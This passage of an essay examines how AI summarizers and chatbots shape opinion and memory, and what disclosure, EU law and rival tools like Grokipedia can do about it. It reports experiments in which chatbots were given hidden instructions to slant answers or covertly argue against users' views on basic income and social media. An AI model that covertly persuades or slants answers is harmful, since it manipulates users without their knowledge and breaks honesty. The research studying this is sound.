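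Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results, at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote the summary and was told to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in the summary was already in the results, so any effect had to come from selection, wording and placement.

The table gives the shift toward the summary's side, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw the same page without a summary.

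| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, such as whether raw milk is good or bad | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention, such as whether to drink it | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Support for a related policy, such as restricting its sale | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

The differences between the two columns were not significant, so the results don't show that warnings change behaviour while praise does not. Putting the summary at the top instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support.

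Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who were less familiar with the subject and on those who trusted AI more. But people reported their familiarity only after seeing the page, which may have influenced their answers.

The summary still had an effect despite the eight results that didn't support its position. But participants could not click on those results, and real AI summaries are rarely as one-sided as these, so the figures probably show what a badly slanted summary could do rather than what a typical one does. Xu and colleagues also measured everything right after participants saw the page.

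Summaries may have their largest effects when readers have no earlier opinion, and few people have long-held opinions about a product such as a headlamp. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* reports a University of California San Diego study of 70 people. Those who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

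### Memories of a car accident

People can at least check a summary of something they saw themselves against their own memory. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested how well that works. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers used two nearly identical 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. One clip had a stop sign at the junction and the other had a yield sign.

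The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words. Of the 20 summaries they collected, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Summaries of that length had room to mention the collision, so the models may not have detected it. The omission is therefore probably a failure to understand the video rather than a preference for playing down accidents. Two short clips and one prompt are also weak evidence of how often AI summaries of other videos go wrong.

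In the memory experiment, 328 people watched one of the clips. A day or two later, they read a summary and answered twelve questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers had edited some of the summaries so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, or the reverse. When the summary matched the clip, 83.6% of participants chose the right sign. When it didn't, only 44.8% did, which is worse than guessing. They still remembered parts of the clip, since 96.6% correctly answered whether it took place by day or by night.

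The experiment updates a 1978 study by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues, which used slides of an accident and the same two signs. They found that misleading information had more effect when people received it just before the test than immediately after seeing the accident, and participants in the new study read their summaries just before the test. The accurate summaries probably reminded some people of the sign, so part of the gap may come from those summaries improving memory rather than misleading ones distorting it. Some participants may also never have noticed the sign and trusted the text.

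The experiment also doesn't show how reading one of the 19 summaries with no collision affects a person's memory. People may accept a wrong road sign because it's easy to overlook, but a missing collision might make them distrust the whole text.

Conversation with an AI may distort memory more than reading does. In the experiment in *Slip through the chat*, 180 people either read three articles, read AI summaries of them, or discussed them with an AI. Talking to a misleading AI made false memories 2.92 times as likely as reading the original articles did.

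### Eight weeks of hidden argument

These experiments showed study participants a text and tested them soon afterwards. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used a setting closer to ordinary life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search and a daily news digest, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups.

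The first group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject briefly, at most once per conversation, when the user and chatbot were discussing topics such as jobs, taxes or automation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about something unrelated.

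Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical referendum. The hidden arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

The chatbot had few opportunities to mention basic income, and after five weeks only a third of the first group had seen it do so. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story in the news digest and suggestions for conversations about money. Even so, 40% of the first group never saw a mention of basic income in the eight weeks.

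People in the first group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the others trusted theirs, and sent about as many messages.

### Why the results can all hold

These findings seem at first to conflict, because a single GPT-4o summary that wasn't designed to persuade apparently moved opinions about four times as far as eight weeks of deliberate persuasion.

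This is partly because many people in the field experiment received no persuasion. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those who did by dividing 0.034 by the proportion of people the hidden instruction reached, about 51%. The result, 0.068, is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Time probably matters too. People in the other experiments answered within minutes, whereas a voter might have seen the chatbot's last remark about basic income weeks before the final survey. The effect was 0.099 among people who'd had a conversation in the previous 24 hours that gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income, and 0.059 among those who'd had one in the previous week. These people weren't randomly selected, so the difference is only weak evidence that the effect fades.

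How settled people's opinions are can explain some differences between experiments. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that a six-minute conversation with a chatbot moved American voters' support for presidential candidates by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. The open conversation about basic income moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 12 points out of 100. Americans have presumably thought more about their presidential candidates than about basic income. But this can't explain why the hidden arguments moved people less than the open conversation did, because both concerned basic income and the participants came from the same pool of voters.

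The biggest difference is probably what people were reading. When the hidden instruction worked, the sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, usually in an answer about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. People who want help with a budget can easily skip two sentences about government policy, but people who ask an AI summarizer about a strike will probably read its answer.

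Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a pilot that comes closer to testing a slanted summarizer. They paid people to discuss social media with the same chatbot for about a week. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, not to volunteer any harms, and to search for and cite favourable sources, while the other half got a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the effect of the history and health summaries.

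| What people read | When the researchers measured opinions | Shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden remarks on basic income, over eight weeks | At the end | 0.03 |
| Default AI history, compared with Wikipedia | Right after reading | 0.14 |
| Slanted answers about social media | While the instruction was active | 0.17 |
| One-sided summary of health search results | Right after reading | 0.25 to 0.27 |
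| AI history with a liberal framing | Right after reading | 0.28 |
| One open argument about basic income | Right after the conversation | 0.36 |

The studies in the table differ in their subjects, questions and participants, so small differences between their results mean little. But a slanted answer on the subject someone asked about seems to move opinion by perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, while passing remarks in answers about other subjects hardly move it. The field experiment is therefore more reassuring about a company secretly telling its chatbot to promote a policy at every opportunity than about a summarizer that slants its answers whenever people ask about that policy.

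In *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) did not find that interacting with an AI persuaded people much more than reading a single generic message. A summary that openly argued a case at length might therefore persuade about as well as a chatbot, though readers would be more likely to notice that it was arguing.

### Do small effects add up?

People who worry about built-in values often reply that a small slant matters because readers encounter it again and again. A simple formula shows what this requires:

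Eₙ = r × Eₙ₋₁ + p

Eₙ is the total shift in a reader's opinion after n weeks, in standard deviations. Each week, a proportion r of the existing shift remains, and everything they read that week adds a new push, p. If p stays the same, Eₙ is p(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), which levels off at p/(1 − r). If nothing fades, r is 1 and Eₙ is n × p.

The social media pilot gives a rough value for r, because the researchers kept asking the same questions after they removed the instruction. The shift fell from 0.17 to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine. A loss of one-sixth a week fits these figures fairly well, so r is about 5/6 and the total levels off at six times the weekly push.

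Suppose a reader asks about strikes every week and each slanted summary adds 0.05, well below the effects of a single reading in the table above. The claim that these small effects add up assumes that the shifts last, the reader's tools slant the same way, and other sources don't counteract them.

| Assumptions | Shift after 10 weeks | Shift after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades, all tools lean the same way, and nothing pushes back | 0.50 | 2.60 |
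| The same, but the shift fades by a sixth each week | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| It fades, and two of the reader's five tools lean the other way | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| The same, and other sources push back by 0.01 a week | 0 | 0 |

The claim holds in the second row, where the reader ends up six times as far from the starting point as after one summary, and nearly as far as one open argument would move them. It fails in the last two rows, even though each summary is just as slanted. The first row is hard to believe, because a shift of 2.6 standard deviations would move someone with an average opinion past 99% of other people.

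The second row also assumes that people ask often enough. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, only weeks before the midterms. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss elections about once every 20 weeks. By then, less than 3% of the previous shift would be left. A few people ask about politics far more often than average, but they tend to have firm opinions already.

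Some effects last longer than others. One of the five questions in the pilot asked whether scientists agree that social media is harmful for mental health. Agreement was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower eight weeks later, when opinions on whether social media does more good than harm had returned to normal. A reader may forget the argument but keep a mistaken idea of what experts think. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that open conversations with an AI can also have lasting effects, making people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days.

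The assumption about direction is more plausible for AI tools than for newspapers. Newspapers in the same city may compete by taking different sides, but the three models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared, each from a different organization, had almost the same Democratic lean after tuning. A reader who switches between similar models may therefore get little correction. But Grok's updates in July 2025 show that a company can move its model the other way. Notes about users can also make the same tool cite more right-leaning articles for a Republican. If two groups of readers drift apart by the same amount, the average opinion doesn't move, and a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the change.

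Other sources can counteract a summary's influence. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, customer reviews could overturn a first impression from an AI summary, though a summary could not overturn one from the reviews. But search engine users often stop at the summary, and on a subject like raw milk, they may not come across another source for months.

The field experiment offers a partial test of the whole claim, since the researchers asked about basic income every week. The effect did not clearly grow over the eight weeks. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings for the subject received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. These results are only weak evidence against accumulation, because even the group with more openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, too few to show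 what a slanted summary every week would do.

Small effects can also add up across people instead of over time. If one million people voted in a referendum and a summarizer moved 1% of them from no to yes, the margin would change by 20,000 votes. Each person would need to read only one summary, and the shift would have to last only until they voted. But the shift would have to go the same way for everyone, and nearly everyone would have to use the tool and ask it about the referendum. The 1-point shift in the field experiment is also compatible with no effect. Velez and colleagues still note that effects of that size could matter in a close election.

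Many decisions don't depend on effects building up over time. Someone who asks once whether raw milk is safe and drinks a glass that evening has acted on the answer, even if the opinion fades within a month.

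## What a summarizer should disclose

If someone drinks raw milk because of one slanted answer, a study that exposes the slant a year later comes too late to help them. It would be more useful to show, alongside the answer, how the system produced it. Transparency can mean disclosing any of five different things, and a summarizer's makers may disclose one without the others.

| What to disclose | Older device | Nearest AI counterpart | What readers would learn | What they still wouldn't know |
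|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of selection | Preface | Published guidelines and system prompt | What the makers are aiming for | Whether a given summary meets that aim |
| Each cut | Ellipsis or blank space | A line naming the subjects left out | What to ask about next | Anything the search never found |
| Source of each statement | Page reference | Citation linked to a passage | Where to check the statement | What else the source contains |
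| Who set the standard | Named editor | Names of the developer, the operator and any sponsor | Whose interests to consider, and where to complain | How much raters and training texts contributed |
| Changes | Kept proofs or edit history | Dated log of models, prompts and guidelines | When answers may have shifted | How far a change affected a particular answer |

Suppose a chatbot gives Karl the three-fact summary of the bus strike that Ruth would have chosen, about pay and the lawful ballot. It could add one line so that Karl knows what else to ask about: "Not covered: arrests and a judge's order at the depot, a delayed ambulance, stranded passengers, managers' bonuses."

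This is easy because the chatbot had a single report with eight facts. If an answer drew on ten web pages, a full list of omissions would be much longer than the answer. The chatbot would have to shorten the list, which again requires a standard of importance.

Censors have sometimes recognized how much a visible cut reveals. In June 1975, after Indira Gandhi's government imposed press censorship in India, the *Indian Express* printed a blank space in place of its editorial. Official guidelines then forbade newspapers to leave their editorial columns blank.

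An editor's name helps readers only if that editor made the decisions. Contributors to the *Encyclopédie* marked their articles with initials or symbols, but readers could not tell from Jaucourt's initials that Le Breton might have altered the text. Similarly, an AI summary may carry only an app's name, although the app's operator and the developer of the underlying model both influenced what the summary includes.

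Wikipedia keeps an unusually complete record of changes. Each article's history page lists its saved versions, with the time, the editor's username or another identifier, and often a short explanation. If someone deletes the ruling on the ballot from an article about the strike, any reader can find the deletion and restore the sentence. Administrators can hide a version, for instance if it contains libel, but the history normally still shows that it existed. However, usernames seldom reveal who an editor works for, and the history doesn't show which facts were never added.

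An AI summarizer's makers could keep a dated public log of whatever shapes its answers, since it has no fixed text to keep a history of. The prompts that xAI published for Grok partly served as such a log.

### What users can see now

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its model to handle political subjects in general, but readers can't tell from them whether a three-sentence summary of a strike will mention the ballot. Anthropic also publishes system prompts for its Claude apps, but in May 2025 the published prompt for Claude 4 left out the web search instructions, which arguably matter most for a news summary.

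Citations are the most common form of disclosure, and the easiest for users to find. But users usually can't see which other pages the system read, or why it preferred one page to another. A citation to a whole web page is also less precise than a page number in a book, and the web page may change after it is cited.

Users can view and delete some of the notes that chatbots store about them. But Hagar, who tested how such notes affect citations, points out that commercial products seldom make the memory system fully visible or controllable. He divides memory into four parts: the stored notes, the rules for retrieving them, how the system writes them out, and how they reach the model. A settings page that lists the notes covers only the first of these. A user who finds "distrusts the mainstream media" there can delete it, but probably can't tell which past answers it affected.

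Since May 2026, NewsGuard's browser extension has shown a trust score next to each source that ChatGPT and Gemini cite (NewsGuard, 2026). When ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS on Ukrainian border crossings, for example, the extension showed a score of 15 out of 100. Neither chatbot provides these ratings itself, so users have to install the extension and pay $4.95 a month. The people most likely to do that are probably already careful about sources.

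The extension also rates publishers rather than individual claims, and Xu and colleagues found little connection between the two ratings in Google's AI Overviews. Because it rates only the sources in the answer, users learn nothing about the better ones the chatbot left out.

NewsGuard also has its own chatbot, and states much more clearly which sources it allows. According to the company, NewsGuard AI uses only news sites that its journalists have rated as generally reliable on nine criteria. The journalists also gave it 41 editorial safeguards, meant to make it cite a source for every fact and report all sides even-handedly. As with Possevino's bibliography, the selection is narrow, but NewsGuard is open about it, so people who dislike its judgment know to go elsewhere.

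Companies could reveal far more. Hagar's test system, TRACE, records the system prompt, the full input before each step, every search and how each note about the user was handled. Few users would want to read all that after a routine question, but a button that showed which pages the system had read and not cited would not be hard to understand.

### A disclosure rule that researchers measured

Medicine offers a good test of whether a published standard changes what summaries contain. In January 2008, a group that sets reporting standards for clinical trials published CONSORT for Abstracts, a checklist of what an abstract should include. Its items include how researchers assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they analyzed, what harms occurred and who funded the trial.

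Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues (2012) examined 955 abstracts published in five leading medical journals between 2006 and 2009 in *Effect of editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts*. They focused on nine items from the CONSORT checklist that fewer than half of the abstracts had reported in 2006. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The Lancet* enforced the checklist. The *BMJ* only mentioned it in its instructions to authors, and *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* did not mention it.

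In the two journals that enforced the checklist, the average abstract included 1.5 of the nine items at the start of 2006 and about 2.6 just before the checklist came out. The average then jumped by 1.5 and reached 5.4 by the end of 2009, 53% more than expected from the earlier trend. The other three journals showed no significant improvement beyond their existing trends, including the *BMJ*, which had told its authors about the checklist.

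Enforcement took little work. The editors emailed authors to ask for a revised abstract, and assistant editors sometimes made further changes. The study was not a randomized trial, and both journals were well funded and had editors who cared enough to enforce a checklist, so they may have been improving their abstracts in other ways too. But a gradual change in habits is hard to reconcile with the sudden improvement right after the checklist came out.

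Elsewhere, progress has been slow. *Reporting Quality of Journal Abstracts for Surgical Randomized Controlled Trials* found that abstracts in five surgical journals reported an average of 6.1 out of 15 items in 2005–2007 and 8.1 in 2014–2016. *Abstracts reporting of HIV/AIDS randomized controlled trials* found that only 2 of 153 abstracts from 2014–2015 included everything on the list.

These before-and-after comparisons may also give the checklist too much credit. Tonkic, Rudan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trial Abstracts*, scored 606 abstracts of trials on diabetic foot disease. The median rose from 6 of 17 items before 2008 to 7 afterwards. But abstracts were already improving before 2008, and the researchers found no significant jump or change in the rate of improvement when the checklist appeared. They found an equally significant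 improvement when they split the abstracts at 2003, 2005 or 2015 instead.

Authors also tended to omit the information a sceptical reader would most want. Only 3.6% of the abstracts on diabetic foot disease explained how the researchers randomized patients. Only 4.8% named the funder, and none of the later surgical abstracts did. Nearly half of the diabetic foot abstracts (48.3%) claimed that a treatment worked without giving the figures needed to check the claim.

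AI companies that publish guidelines are so far in roughly the *BMJ*'s position, except that they can also train their models on those guidelines. They could probably enforce a checklist more easily than *The Lancet* did, by having a second model check each summary of a trial and send it back if the trial's length or number of patients is missing. This would have caught the diabetes drug summary that left out the trial's 26-week length. A checklist for news would be much harder to write, since nobody has agreed on what every account of a strike must contain.

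### A warning that made correct answers less convincing

Disclosure, which is meant to make people more careful, may also make them wary of correct answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which was told to argue for the economists' view while staying truthful.

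Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI models have biases in no particular political direction and that the companies try to correct them. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Half of these warnings also included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

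| Before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale from 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| No message | 1.20 |
| Warning of bias toward the other party | 0.93 |
| The same warning with the photograph | 0.86 |

The stronger warning therefore reduced the chatbot's effect by 28% (95% CI 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Both partisan warnings had a significantly larger effect than the message about bias in general. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly.

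People who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more than the others. This mostly helped them keep a mistaken belief, though in another setting it might look like the critical reading that teachers hope for. They also became less willing to let an AI challenge their views again.

The result is weaker evidence against honest disclosure than it may seem. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats that the chatbot leaned Republican and Republicans that it leaned Democratic, so at least one warning was inaccurate. The chatbot also always argued for the expert view. If it had argued for a falsehood, a warning that cut its influence by 28% would have been good. Warned participants still moved nearly three-quarters as far as the others, so the warning didn't make them reject everything they read.

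The experiment suggests that a general label is imprecise. Someone who reads "this chatbot leans left" has a reason to discount every sentence, including the true ones. But a note that a summary of the strike leaves out the arrests gives Karl no reason to doubt the reported fall in drivers' pay. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of notice in an experiment, so we can only guess how their effects on trust differ.

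### What European law requires

The European Union has some of the most detailed disclosure rules. The transparency duties in Article 50 of its AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that amendments postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties. The only exception was for generative systems already on the market, which had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

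The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, set out four duties. Three of them could affect summaries:

- People who deal directly with an AI system must be able to know that it is one, unless this is obvious.
- Generated text must carry a mark that software can detect, unless the system only does standard editing or doesn't substantially change the material or its meaning.
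- Anyone who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The remaining duty concerns systems that recognize emotions or sort people by physical features.

The exception for reviewed text makes sense because it replaces the label with a responsible editor. But all three rules concern whether a machine wrote something, so a chatbot could follow them all and still give Karl only Ruth's three facts.

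The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, comes closer to covering the choices made in a summary. Article 27 requires platforms that recommend content to explain the main criteria they use and how much each counts, which would disclose a selection standard. However, according to Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, this requirement does not apply to search engines. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the first AI chatbot so designated, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to publish ChatGPT's main criteria under Article 27.

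The designation does bring other duties, which start in January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service creates, reduce them, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The law lists harm to media pluralism as one such risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and how this affects publishers' visibility.

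If the Commission agrees, the law will regulate selection indirectly. An audit might show that ChatGPT rarely cites small local papers, but Karl would not learn from it what his own answer left out. It is also unsettled how far the rules cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. The designation relied on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that they are only some of ChatGPT's users.

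Researchers' access to data may matter more than anything users see. Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks, and others have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using the same law to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing clicks away from news sites.

### Would anyone read it?

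Few people read disclosures. Pew found that Google users rarely click even on the sources cited in an AI summary, and hardly anyone will read a long document about a model's intended behaviour before asking for the news. But a disclosure that only a few people read can still protect many others. The students who told Bradbury about the cuts to *Fahrenheit 451* were a tiny share of his readers, and the publisher restored the text for everyone. People also notice a short message at the right moment, as the bias warnings showed. So the line about what a summary doesn't cover should appear next to the summary, and the log of changes can go on a page that mostly journalists visit.

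A harder problem is that nobody can write down much of a model's standard, because even its developer may not know why the model left out the ballot. Newspapers had a milder version of this problem, since White could not correctly explain why he had shortened Pegler's columns.

A company that can't explain why its summarizer keeps some facts and drops others can still measure which ones it keeps. It could take a thousand reports on strikes, count how often the summaries keep the facts about pay, arrests and court rulings, and publish the figures with each new version. Readers would learn more from those figures than from a promise of balance. Someone would have to choose the categories, as someone had to choose the ratings for Ruth and Karl, but critics could see and dispute the choice.

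Some people would read a disclosure closely in order to exploit it. Huo reported that the Kalamazoo Beacon, which published only stories about one Democratic candidate, already labelled its pages as "news articles" in code that search engines can read but visitors don't normally see. If OpenAI announced that ChatGPT gives extra weight to pages with that label, campaigns would add it. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns, told Huo that there is now a "competition for curation", in which campaigns try to get their material picked up and AI companies try not to fall for it.

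The success of the Ballot Brief shows that secrecy has not stopped this competition. The risk also depends on what a company discloses. A list of what an answer left out is of little use to a campaign, but the exact weights of a ranking system are very useful. A company can reasonably publish its general standard and show the weights only to auditors.

Even a detailed standard can be safe to publish if meeting it takes real work. To get a good rating from NewsGuard, a site has to disclose its owners and correct its errors, among other things. A propagandist who did all that honestly would be much less effective. DiResta thinks the sites behind the Beacon should have disclosed their funding, or at least that they were connected. If they had, a chatbot could have passed the information on.

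### Testing from outside

If companies won't disclose enough, outsiders can test their products, as they did with the Senate races and the sites posing as local news. A test doesn't depend on the company's honesty, and it covers what the model learned as well as what its developers intended. Testing may well be better than disclosure for finding a tool's standard of selection, because counting citations shows what the tool did rather than what its maker hoped to do, which is all an editor's preface can state.

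But testers have standards of their own. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time." Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half apparently failed only for bias or source selection. Whether that is alarming depends on what Forum AI counts as bias or a bad source. Testers should disclose these criteria for the same reasons summarizers should.

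Testing also can't replace the other kinds of disclosure. Karl needs to know what is missing from the answer in front of him, and he can't learn that from an average over 3,100 questions. A tester usually can't find out from the answers alone who paid for a website or what an operator wrote in a hidden prompt.

Timing is also a problem because companies can change a model without changing its name. Hagar's software can run trials in random order, so an update halfway through is less likely to be mistaken for the effect of a note about the user. Random ordering protects a comparison made this week, but it doesn't help a voter who complains in December about an October answer, unless someone kept a copy.

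## Many views or one: what pluralism could mean for AI filtering

Readers who learn that a summarizer leans one way can do little about it unless they have an alternative. Under external pluralism, many tools have different slants and readers choose among them, as they do with newspapers. Under internal pluralism, one tool presents the main competing views. A single tool could also let each user adjust its slant.

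To compare these arrangements, suppose the bus strike sets off a national debate about whether the law should let bus drivers strike at all. Public opinion divides like this:

| Position | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| Allow strikes without new limits | 25% |
| Allow strikes, but require a minimum service | 40% |
| Ban strikes, but let an independent arbitrator set pay | 20% |
| Ban strikes | 15% |

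Ruth, the union official, holds the view at the top of the table, and Karl, the shopkeeper, holds the one at the bottom.

### Rival tools

If a union federation and a chamber of commerce each ran a summarizer, Ruth and Karl could each use one they trusted. Each tool could be open about its outlook, and a curious reader could consult both. But the 60% of people who hold one of the middle positions might not find either tool very useful.

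Rivalry of this kind is old. Zwinger, who claimed to report other people's words in good faith, was a Protestant. His *Theatrum* grew from one volume in 1565 to four in 1586, according to the biographical entry *Beyerlinck, Laurence*. Laurentius Beyerlinck, an Antwerp churchman who had studied with the Jesuits, later reworked and enlarged it. His version, the *Magnum theatrum vitae humanae*, appeared in Cologne in 1631, four years after his death, in seven volumes and an index.

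The full title includes "syntagma catholicum", or Catholic compendium. In Latin, *catholicum* can also mean "universal", and the publishers may have been happy with both meanings. Printers in Lyon and Venice reissued the work in 1678 and 1707, so it evidently found buyers. Since Beyerlinck built on Zwinger's collection, Protestants and Catholics who owned their own side's version probably read many of the same stories.

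Elon Musk's company xAI has done something similar with Wikipedia. In October 2025 it opened Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its model Grok, with about 885,000 articles. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that the first release borrowed heavily from Wikipedia, but its articles were longer and cited more questionable sources, including conversations with Grok itself. Beyerlinck's buyers could tell whose side he was on, but xAI presents Grokipedia as less biased than Wikipedia, not as a conservative alternative.

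Wikipedia and Grokipedia rely on noticeably different sources. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, updated October 2026) compared 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. News reports made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Wikipedia's share of academic sources was about 2.7 times as high as Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's share of publications by think tanks and non-profit groups was 2.7 times as high as Wikipedia's, and its share of user-generated content, such as tweets and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as high.

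These categories describe who published a source, not whether it is right. The mix was nearly identical for Switzerland and the iPod, and very different for the Holocaust and the American Revolutionary War. It was just as different for *Warriors*, a series of children's novels about wild cats, so politics can't explain every gap.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) measures slant in biographies of American politicians. For each sentence, a language model estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is the average conservative probability minus the average liberal one. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats'.

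A politician's ideology explained this difference between the parties. For 1,022 politicians, Koch and Posztos had scores calculated from votes in Congress, running from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). In November, the gap between the encyclopedias followed this line:

Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

For a politician at +0.5, Grokipedia's biography leans 0.18 further right than Wikipedia's. For one at −0.5, it leans 0.05 further left. The two encyclopedias agree at a score of about −0.3, and Democrats fall on both sides of that point, so their shifts roughly cancel out. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. But Grokipedia is also 0.067 to the right of Wikipedia for a politician in the exact centre, which could mean that Grokipedia leans right, that Wikipedia leans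 left, or both. The method also can't distinguish an article that takes a conservative's side from one that describes the same person's conservative positions in more detail.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four AI models rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Even Grok rated Wikipedia as more neutral, though by the smallest margin of the four. Articles in both encyclopedias tended to flatter politicians, but Grokipedia's were more favorable to those on the economic right and Wikipedia's to social liberals.

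The judges disagreed with one another far more than the encyclopedias differed. Claude rated only 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own policy. When they removed the definition from the instructions, 86% of a sample of ratings stayed the same. This doesn't rule out Wikipedia's influence, because the models may have learned what a neutral encyclopedia sounds like from Wikipedia, a common training text.

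Competition from Grokipedia may even improve Wikipedia. Leung and Strumpf, cited by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. They found that after Grokipedia opened, pages with a counterpart there got more readers and more edits, and editing increased most where the two articles differed most. Readers have less chance to improve Grokipedia. They can suggest corrections, but Koch and Posztos report that nobody has reviewed these since around April 2026.

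The main weakness of rival tools is that readers may use only the one from their own side. Karl has no obvious reason to open the union's summarizer. Stray and colleagues, who tested balanced answers on contested issues, would rather have one AI source that everyone trusts than several that are each trusted by a different hostile group. Readers may also get a rival's account without choosing it, since AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026.

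Competing models can also leave out the same views. The models in the Senate study cited very different pages, but *POW* (2025) tested which political positions models will express and found that most seemed unable or unwilling to express authoritarian-left or liberal-right views. A reader who consulted ten such models would still not encounter those views.

### One tool that presents several views

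Wikipedia's editors try to fit competing views into one article. Their neutral point of view policy requires them to represent all significant views published by reliable sources, without taking sides or stating seriously contested claims as facts. They must also give each view space in proportion to its prominence in those sources, which they call due weight. A view's popularity with the public doesn't count, so the article on the Earth gives no space to the idea that it is flat.

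On the strike question, an editor would look at what labour lawyers, economists and major newspapers had published. If they mostly discussed minimum-service rules, those would fill most of the article, and an outright ban might get a sentence even though 15% of the public wants a ban. Karl could object on the article's public discussion page, which he can't do with a chatbot's answer. But editors applying due weight still have to decide which sources are reliable, and much of the argument shifts from views to that decision.

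Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu (2018) compared this crowd of editors with professionals in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* They counted phrases typical of congressional Democrats or Republicans in nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Wikipedia's articles were more slanted overall and leaned more toward the Democrats, but they were longer, and the two encyclopedias hardly differed in slant per word. Wikipedia articles with more revisions showed less bias, which suggests that editors correct one another, whereas a summary that a model writes for one reader gets no such revisions.

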